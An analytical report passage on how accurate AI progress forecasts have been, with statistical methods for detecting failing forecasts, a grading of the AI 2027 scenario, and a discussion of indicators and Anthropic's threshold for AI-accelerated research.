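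Some forecasters have assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. In a 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. That soon stopped being true with deep learning, in which a neural network learns from examples. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, with no entries for programming, mathematics, question answering or image generation.

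For such tasks, Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, which shows that a system with limited computing power can do them. AI developers already have about as much computing power and data as a brain uses to learn most tasks, so he thinks they lack a good enough algorithm. He assumes that finding one will take between 10^30 operations, about the most that could already have been spent on AI, and 10^45, the most that evolution could have used. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, a 1,000-fold increase in computation by 2030 covers three of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

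The 20% estimate depends on the arbitrary assumption that every power of ten is equally likely. But unlike a trend line, the argument allows for an ability that AI doesn't yet have. A funder judging whether AI will soon design good evaluations, for example, should ask what makes the task hard, whether developers have a way to train for it, and how quickly scores on other tasks have risen.

### Breaks that no curve can show

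Some causes of a trend break don't show up in earlier measurements. Someone who fitted a curve to AI models in mid-2024 could not have predicted from it that reasoning models would arrive a few months later and speed up progress. Another new paradigm could speed up progress just as unpredictably.

Political decisions can also change the pace. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the proposed voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it. Whether companies slow down depends on negotiations and laws, and forecasters can't predict those from measurements of earlier models. They can't predict an investment collapse that way either. A collapse could slow AI progress, although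 the effect might be delayed because companies could keep using the data centres they had already built.

Forecasters can allow for these breaks by giving each one a probability. Suppose a foundation's trend line implies a 70% chance that AI will reach a working-year horizon within four years if progress isn't interrupted. The foundation gives a 65% chance to no interruption, a 25% chance to a political or financial slowdown that would cut the 70% to 10%, and a 10% chance to a new paradigm that would raise it to 95%. The overall chance is 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 58%. If the foundation instead gave a 45% chance each to no interruption and a slowdown, the overall chance would fall to about 46%, even though the trend line and its margin of error hadn't changed.

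## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The largest miss was in mathematics, where AI solved one of the most famous open problems decades before most researchers expected. Forecasts of economic effects have been more accurate, because most people expected little change in employment or output by 2026 and there has been little.

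### The scored forecasts

Much of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

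The participants underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the benchmark scores that AI later reached. For MATH, a set of competition math problems, experts had given 21% and superforecasters 9%. The figures were 25% and 7% for MMLU, and 44% and 20% for QuALITY, a test of reading long passages.

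The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the standing panel of experts that forecasts AGI. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, roughly once a month. Most questions run to 2027, 2030 or 2040, but AI progress has already exceeded some of the forecasts.

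Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

A fourth source is an AI Digest survey that asked 421 people, most with some experience in AI, to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the answers. Several questions in the table use FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

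| Who | When | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Mid-2022 | Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | Reached in July 2025 |
| Experts in the tournament | Mid-2022 | Same | 8.6% | Same |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Year AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize kind | About 2054 | 2026 |
| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
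| Panel experts | Summer 2025 | FrontierMath score, 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Public | Summer 2025 | Same | 50% | Same |
| Todd | 2025 | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Panel experts | Late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Panel superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May |
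| Public | Spring 2026 | Same | 3 hours | Same |
| Elon Musk | December 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | "Increasingly likely" by the end of 2025 | Not by then |
| Demis Hassabis | Early 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | Perhaps in 18 months | About 20 months |

Most of the panel expected a time horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026, and Todd says AI reached that in April.

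### Why forecasts of test scores were too low

In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the newer, faster one, but AI stayed on the faster trend. He also misjudged how scores rise. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so going from 2% to 4% is about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

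The starting figure might also help explain why Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the AI Digest group's for the end of 2025. The panel's baseline was 19%, although OpenAI's o3 model had scored 24% in December 2024.

A forecast can look too low because its baseline was wrong, even if it assumed too much growth. The panel saw an estimate that AI assisted with 2% of American working hours, and most members expected about 4% by the end of 2025. The outcome was 5.7%. The economists who produced the baseline later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the figures are comparable, use grew by about 40%, while the panel had expected it to double.

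Some of the tests are also very small. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro just after the survey closed, a level the median expert had not expected until 2030. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15. The best models had previously solved one each, and the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 meant about two. The experts still underestimated progress, but only by about three problems.

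The AI Digest survey is the main exception to the pattern of forecasts underestimating AI progress. Its median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. They were too low for computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

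However, these forecasters were unusual, since half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The timing of their answers also mattered. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median FrontierMath forecast from people who answered before the model o3 appeared was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the date being forecast. People who answered after seeing o3's score gave much higher forecasts. The combined median was therefore accurate in large part because o3 appeared while the survey was open.

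The survey's most important miss for a funder of safety research may be its forecast about weapons risk. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help.

### The mathematics miss

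In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median answer was about 2054, which meant a wait of about 29 years. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Rewording the question can shift such medians by a decade or more, but that isn't nearly enough to explain the error.

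The panel answered a similar question between 18 August and 15 September 2025, a year before the solution. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) received answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, and both groups gave a median probability of about 20% for a solution by 2030. The experts disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Todd gave 7% for a solution by the end of 2027.

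METR's trend in time horizons, published three months after the survey in March 2025, would have given a better date for AI solving a Millennium problem than the researchers did, but still a poor one. Suppose such a problem takes a mathematician 40 working years, or 80,000 hours. Reaching that from GPT-4's time horizon of four minutes in March 2023 takes about 20 doublings, which at seven months each gives a date of late 2034. The 40 years are a guess, and a hundred times as much work would add almost four years. The calculation also assumes that a trend in software tasks applies to mathematics.

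Forecasts extrapolated from FrontierMath scores depend heavily on the starting point. At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have assumed that the odds of a model solving a problem would keep growing by the same factor every year. Measured from o3's score of 24% a year earlier, the odds had roughly doubled, which implied a score of about 55% by September 2026. Measured from the 2% that models scored just before o3, the odds had grown more than 30-fold, which implied about 90%. The actual score was 94%.

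Even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores wouldn't have shown when the Navier–Stokes problem would be solved. FrontierMath problems have known answers, and Todd had expected a wider gap between solving such problems and having a new idea. Every earlier model had scored zero on famous unsolved problems, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

In mid-2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points on a plane. The clearest signs that this was coming had appeared only months before. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that no earlier AI proof had "come close" to the same standard. It also describes how a mathematician then got a publicly available model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, to reproduce the result. The ability may therefore have existed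 before anyone looked for it, and if so, even a forecaster who checked every published result would have had little warning.

The best early clue that AI would solve a Millennium problem came from someone with inside knowledge. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains how Dan Mayland used this remark. He noted that the seven problems had existed for about 100 years on average and that people had solved one. Taken literally, that rate of one solution in 700 problem-years gives about a 4% chance that any of the remaining six would be solved in the next five years. But Mayland gave most weight to Hassabis's remark and put the chance of an AI solution by 2030 at 40%, twice the panel's median.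 OpenAI was the first to solve one with AI, within about two months of the date Hassabis had suggested.

Mayland gave a 2% probability for 2027, because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. If the panel's organisers require that recognition, a solution from September 2026 can't count before late 2028. Mayland's 2% would then score almost perfectly, and so would the 7% that Todd calls "woefully off". Anyone using such a record should check what the question required, since a forecaster who was surprised by the AI can still score well by reading the rules carefully.

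### Company leaders and the economy

Todd concludes that AI company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly. When they predicted something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. Nobody knows how to extend this rule to longer forecasts. If leaders are always up to a year early, something they predict in three years would arrive in three to four. If the delay grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, it would arrive in three to nine years, and the foundation's eight-year training project might finish in time.

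Leaders' statements are also hard to score because they rarely come with a probability or a clear test. Musk's claim that AI would exceed any single human is one of the few whose date has passed. In August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) judged that AI agents were still far from able to organise a typical wedding for 100 guests, which many people can do.

The deadlines for the boldest claims haven't passed yet. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029. Amodei also said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The panel's median expert expects far less disruption, with the number of white-collar jobs growing by 2% between January 2025 and December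 2030, compared with the 6.8% implied by the recent trend.

So far, AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, as Todd and most other forecasters expected. This is a weak test of their judgement, since anyone who always predicts no change would also have been right. On other measures, forecasters made errors in both directions. The AI Digest group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies had $30.4 billion. The group also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

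An older analysis by a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI show a similar gap, with agents' reliability on everyday research growing more slowly than the benchmark trends implied. Moving every AI forecast earlier in response to the recent misses could therefore make forecasts of practical effects less accurate.

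### When extrapolation beat judgement

In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules over two to three years, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

That result covers all 38 questions, only some of which were about AI. Many asked about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well. On climate technology, experts overestimated progress instead. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The tournament is better evidence that individual judgement adds little to a trend than that people always underestimate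 technology.

The time-horizon question allows a rough comparison for AI alone. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling every seven months, about the same as the trend since 2019. METR had measured a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, and extending that trend would have given 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. AI passed three hours within weeks, so the recent trend looks like the better guide, though METR's tasks may be too short to confirm this.

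Extrapolation over a few months also worked reasonably well. Extending METR's three trends from Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 to Mythos Preview in April 2026 gives 50% time horizons of about 9, 11 and 15 hours. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours. The 15-hour forecast, from the trend fitted to the newest models, came closest, but METR's estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with all three.

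But extrapolating a trend can be inaccurate even over one year. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected revenue to keep growing two- to threefold a year. From the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, that would have given at most $19.2 billion. Growth instead sped up to 4.8-fold, and revenue reached $30.4 billion.

Extending a recent trend has predicted quantities that people already measure at least as well as typical expert judgement, over periods of a few months to about three years. There is no comparable record for periods of five years or more. For new abilities, such as solving a Millennium problem, both methods did badly.

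### Older predictions

People have been forecasting human-level AI since at least the 1950s, but their forecasts are hard to learn from. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when it would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The predictions looked much the same whether or not they came from experts, and newer ones closely resembled older ones that had already failed.

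Surveys of researchers give later dates, which have sometimes barely changed over several years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) gives a combined date of 2061 from its 2016 survey and 2059 from preliminary results six years later. The date then moved by more than a decade in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT appeared. No one can score these answers yet, but such a large change after six years of almost none suggests that researchers were reacting to progress they hadn't foreseen.

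Researchers have done better on smaller milestones. The 2016 survey asked 352 of them about 32 specific tasks, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with what AI could do about seven years later. The article judged the researchers' overall view of progress "just right", so they haven't always been too cautious.

### Why the record is a weak guide to later milestones

The superforecasters were badly wrong about AI in the tournament, but their four errors are closer to one error than to four, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all four outcomes. They gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the outcomes on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of those probabilities, about one in 32,000. If they were as strongly correlated as the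 probabilities allow, the chance would be 2.3%.

Most of the later misses also share a cause, the fast growth that began with reasoning models in late 2024. If that growth had stopped in 2025, many of the same forecasters would now look too optimistic. A forecaster who did well in this period may have understood AI better than others, or may just have tended to expect fast progress.

Judging forecasts before they are due adds another bias. If a score passes the level predicted for 2030 by 2026, the forecast was clearly too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until 2030. Suppose ten people make forecasts for 2030, and five are far too low and five far too high. A review in 2026 might find five clear misses, all of them too low. Todd's review includes several forecasts that weren't yet due, so it probably makes underestimation look somewhat more common than it will turn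 out to be.

People also choose which forecasts to review, and a striking miss makes a better article than a forecast that was roughly right. Planned Obsolescence reduced this problem by publishing ten forecasts in January 2026 and scoring all of them in August. The writer gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five others. By August, AI had clearly done two of the likelier tasks and probably a third. It had also done one of the less likely ones, at least in spirit, by proving results good enough for a top mathematics journal. One success in five is what we should expect from 20% forecasts. The writer concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, but added that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

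So far, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions has been little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, that accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. According to Epoch AI, this can happen because two forecasters may agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores matter for automating real work, a disagreement that can't be resolved by the scores themselves.

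Some questions about later milestones also depend on opinion. The panel's experts forecast which scenario panel members would choose in 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert gave 23% to "rapid" progress, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer by 2030. This isn't the same as the probability of rapid progress, because an expert who is certain that progress will be rapid might still expect many colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected its description after titotal pointed out the difference, according to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

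The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A foundation that waits to see which group was right before funding a three-year project can't start it until 2030.

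## How can one tell that a forecast is failing?

A forecast is probably failing if outcomes keep falling outside its ranges or on the same side of its central estimates. Forecasters can check for both with simple statistics, but most AI forecasts don't yet have enough outcomes to test. Funders can also watch indicators, such as the share of AI research that AI systems do, and set thresholds at which they will review their plans. AI companies hold the best data on some of these indicators, so outsiders often can't tell whether a threshold has been reached.

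### Scoring probabilities and ranges

For yes-or-no questions, forecasters can use the Brier score from the IARPA tournament. With N questions, it is

Brier score = (2/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

A poor score may only mean that the questions were hard. A better test is to compare it with the score expected if the forecaster's probabilities are right, which is the average of 2p(1 − p) across the questions, where p is the probability given to each event. Someone who gives ten events an 80% chance each should expect about 0.32. If only five of them happen, the score is 0.68, worse than answering 50% every time. If the events are independent and 80% was the right probability, five or fewer would happen only about 3% of the time.

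For quantities, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, forecasters can check *interval coverage*:

coverage = number of outcomes inside their intervals / number of forecasts

If the forecasts are sound, 80% intervals should contain about 80% of the outcomes. Suppose the foundation relies on five independent forecasts with 80% intervals. The chance of exactly k misses is

C(5, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(5−k)

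where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k forecasts out of five. This gives a 33% chance of no misses, 41% of one and 26% of two or more. Two misses are therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong.

Two misses in the same direction are stronger evidence that a forecast is failing, provided that someone named the direction beforehand. If the forecasts are well calibrated, each outcome has only a 10% chance of landing above its interval, so a sceptic who says in advance that the forecasts are too low will see two or more of the five outcomes do so 8% of the time. A sceptic who picks the direction after seeing the results will find two or more misses on one side 16% of the time.

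The foundation could wait for three misses of any kind, which would cut the chance of a false alarm to 6%. But if the forecaster's "80%" intervals contain only half the outcomes, the foundation would fail to detect the problem half the time. With 20 independent forecasts, waiting for eight misses would give it a 3% chance of a false alarm and an 87% chance of catching the same overconfident forecaster.

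AI forecasts are rarely independent, however. As with the superforecasters' four misses on AI tests, one improvement can move many outcomes at once. A rough guide to how much evidence such forecasts provide is

effective number of forecasts = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between the errors. If r is 0.3, 20 forecasts provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

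### Small errors that add up

Coverage treats an outcome near the edge of an interval the same as one in the middle. To catch a steady bias, forecasters can keep a running total of signed errors:

eᵢ = (outcome − central forecast) / standard deviation of the forecast

S = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

If forecasts are unbiased, their positive and negative errors should roughly cancel out. One can check this by adding up the errors, each measured as the outcome minus the forecast, divided by the forecast's standard deviation. If the forecasts are also independent, the sum of n errors will be within about 2√n of zero 95% of the time. Suppose five errors are 0.9, 1.1, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.0. Their sum is 4.9, above the limit of about 4.5, so the forecasts are probably too low. Checking only whether outcomes fall inside their 80% intervals would miss this, because such intervals usually extend 1.28 standard deviations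 each way and so contain all five outcomes.

Checking the total after every outcome makes a false alarm more likely. Over five checks, the chance rises from about 5% to about 13%. A forecaster should therefore set the check dates in advance or use a wider limit.

For a trend forecast, the most direct check is to fit the slope again as new models appear. The standard error of the new slope is

σ / √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²)

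where d is each model's release date in years, d̄ is the average date and σ is the usual distance of a model from the line. Measurements spread over a longer period give a more precise slope.

Suppose a forecaster expects time horizons to double every seven months, or 1.7 times a year, but they are now doubling every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year. A new model appears every two months, and σ is half a doubling, which roughly matches METR's usual margin of a factor of two. After six months, there are four models, and the standard error of the estimated rate is 1.3 doublings a year, almost as large as the difference of 1.6 between the expected and actual rates. After a year, there are seven models and the standard error is 0.57, so the difference is nearly three standard errors and hard to dismiss.

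A line fitted to the whole history would hide most of this change. If models were released at even intervals over six years at the slower pace and one year at the faster pace, the line would still give a doubling time of about 6.7 months.

### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario can be monitored in a similar way if its authors include numbers.

 

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what happened in its first year. For each quantity they estimated a *pace multiplier*, which is 1 if progress matches the scenario and 0.5 if it is half as fast.

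OpenAI's valuation gives a rough illustration. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. The scenario predicted valuations of $500 billion by June, but OpenAI reached that figure in October. The growth took about six months instead of about two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

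In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress on the quantitative predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, with more data, they gave a preliminary estimate of 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

The choice of average matters as much as the new data. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories, and their main ways of combining the categories gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They consider this second method a worse guide, and it does give more weight to categories with more predictions.

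The table stretches the scenario's dates by each multiplier. In the original, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

| Estimate | Multiplier | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, lowest category average | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| February, main estimate | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| February, median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
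| August, low end | 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| August, high end | 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The February data alone give dates for automated coding that are 11 months apart. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their main estimate to a takeoff that begins in mid-2028 and ends in mid-2030.

A multiplier also depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally published, which contained an error. Coding uplift got a low grade mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, so their figure for the end of that year was close to the scenario's starting point.

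Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of their qualitative predictions on pace. For example, AI agents that run errands struggled to win many users, as predicted. But qualitative predictions are easier to grade generously than quantitative ones, and they were grading their own. They published their quantitative gradings in a spreadsheet, so others can at least check those.

Even a multiplier of exactly 1 wouldn't show that the scenario is right about what drives progress. In *AI 2027*, progress speeds up because AI does more of the research. But benchmark scores could keep pace with the scenario for two years just because companies were buying far more chips. The scenario would then look accurate until spending levelled off and progress fell behind. Testing the explanation requires measuring how much AI contributes to research, which is one of the quantities the authors are least sure of.

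An average grade can also hide the result for the most important part of a scenario. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that *AI 2027* doesn't reach the speed-up METR found at Anthropic until early 2027, which would put real progress a few months ahead of the scenario. But the August grading found progress 10–30% slower than the scenario. Both can be right, because most of the graded quantities could be late while AI's contribution to research is early. A foundation worried about a sudden acceleration should look at the grade for that contribution separately.

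### What to watch

Sarma and colleagues propose five kinds of indicator, each tied to a dispute about the future of AI. For instance, the share of AI research done by AI bears on whether progress could suddenly accelerate. The table shows whether outsiders can observe each indicator and whether it would warn a research funder in time. These assessments are this report's rough judgements, not RAND's.

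| Indicator | Can outsiders observe it? | Does it give warning in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on reasoning tests unlike the training data | Yes, for released models | Yes, until models master the tests |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Only what companies publish | Perhaps, if companies publish quickly |
| Productivity and depth of adoption | Yes, in surveys and official statistics | Too late for most safety research |
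| Spending on computing power | Partly | Yes, because companies commit money years ahead |
| Abilities that threaten national security | Partly, since testers keep some results secret | Only if testers see models before release |

Spending gives the earliest warning that a forecast is failing. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, much of it running to 2045. But outsiders can't see how a company divides its chips between training and other uses. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess, which they were very unsure of, was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier.

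Reasoning tests are public, but they go out of date quickly. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described the best models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September the best score was 94%. Sarma and colleagues recommend checking several imperfect indicators often, because yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

### Two example triggers

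Sarma and colleagues also suggest two events that should make planners revise any assumption that AGI is far away. One is that AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. The other is that AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Outsiders can test released models against the software trigger, but its wording is vague enough that reasonable people could disagree about whether the agents that wrote an imperfect web browser and C compiler had already reached it. A clearer version might require an AI to complete, without help, at least ten of 20 unpublished projects that would each take a skilled engineer 80 hours or more. Someone would have to create those projects, because none of METR's older tasks takes more than 30 hours.

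This trigger gives some warning, but not enough for slow research. Going from 80 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or 33 months if time horizons double every seven months and 17 months if they double every 3.6 months. A three-year project that began on the day AI reached the trigger would finish too late in either case. Outsiders would also lose whatever time passed before the company released the model.

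The research trigger is harder to observe because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the most informative data, such as records of code changes and research productivity, belong to the companies. Anthropic has published one measure, described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, which grades AI's role in each area of research from 0 (no involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. Claude had reached that level for 26% of the work by August 2026, up from below 1% in February.

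Whether this is close to RAND's 50% depends on what "substantially automated" means. If it means level 4, Anthropic was about halfway to 50% in August. But AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, so under a looser definition the company had passed the trigger long before. The timing is also hard to predict. If the level-4 share keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, it will reach 50% around February 2027. If the odds of work being at level 4 have instead kept growing by the same factor each month, the share had already reached 50% by October 2026.

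The trigger could also come too late. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed by October, only two months after Claude led about a quarter of the work. A funder who waited until Claude led half of the work could miss the start of the acceleration. Sarma and colleagues point out that research may be getting harder and companies may need more automation just to maintain their pace, so the trigger could instead come too early.

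They warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, but none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. People also disagree about what a milestone means once AI reaches it. This is a good reason not to fix the response in advance, but a funder can still decide beforehand at what point a review must take place, because without a required review it is easy to explain away each milestone as it arrives.

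### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. Version 3 described this as AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean either that AI's overall abilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, and it published a clearer definition in version 3.1.

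METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already criticised the argument in Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, reports that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident because AI had become too capable for the company's best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but didn't believe AI had doubled its speed.

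METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data. It also read a private version of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). 80,000 Hours reports that the public version put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

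METR published its findings on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a comment quoted by thezvi, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy. Five days later, Anthropic amended the registration statement for its stock market flotation. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic declares in the filing that it has met the threshold, based on its current rate of progress and what it expects from its next models.

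The August and November statements don't necessarily contradict each other, because the first was about the speed-up so far and the second relied partly on future models. An estimate of 1.97 is also "less than a factor of 2", but METR's range for the true speed-up is 1.3 to 3, so the 0.03 difference is meaningless. Readers would have learned much more from the estimate and its range than from a statement that it was below 2.

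A forecast's wording can decide whether it has come true, even when everyone accepts the same evidence. On METR's central estimates, Anthropic's pace is twice the old one with AI's help and would be about 1.2 times the old one without it, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic would then meet a threshold that requires the overall pace to double, but not one that requires AI alone to double it.

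The choice of baseline period also matters. Version 3 of the policy used progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in the later period was already 1.5 times as fast as in the earlier one, a further doubling would make it three times as fast as in 2018 to 2024.

Outsiders had few ways to check any of this. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, 13 months before its findings appeared. METR needed unreleased models' scores and about 15 interviews with staff to establish this. In return for that access, Anthropic could redact anything in the published version.

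Anthropic also wrote the threshold, collected the data and decided when to declare it met. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company can change the policy at any time. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review its risk reports, and METR's work shows that such reviewers can disagree in public. But METR had no power to declare the threshold met.

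A foundation can avoid some of these problems by writing its own trigger. For example, it could agree to review its plans if METR or Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved at least 1.5 times as fast over the past year as over the year before. This trigger specifies the baseline, the period and who makes the estimate. A threshold of 1.5 also allows for publication delays better than a threshold of 2 would. The foundation would still miss an acceleration that had so far affected only unreleased models.

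## When should new evidence change research priorities?

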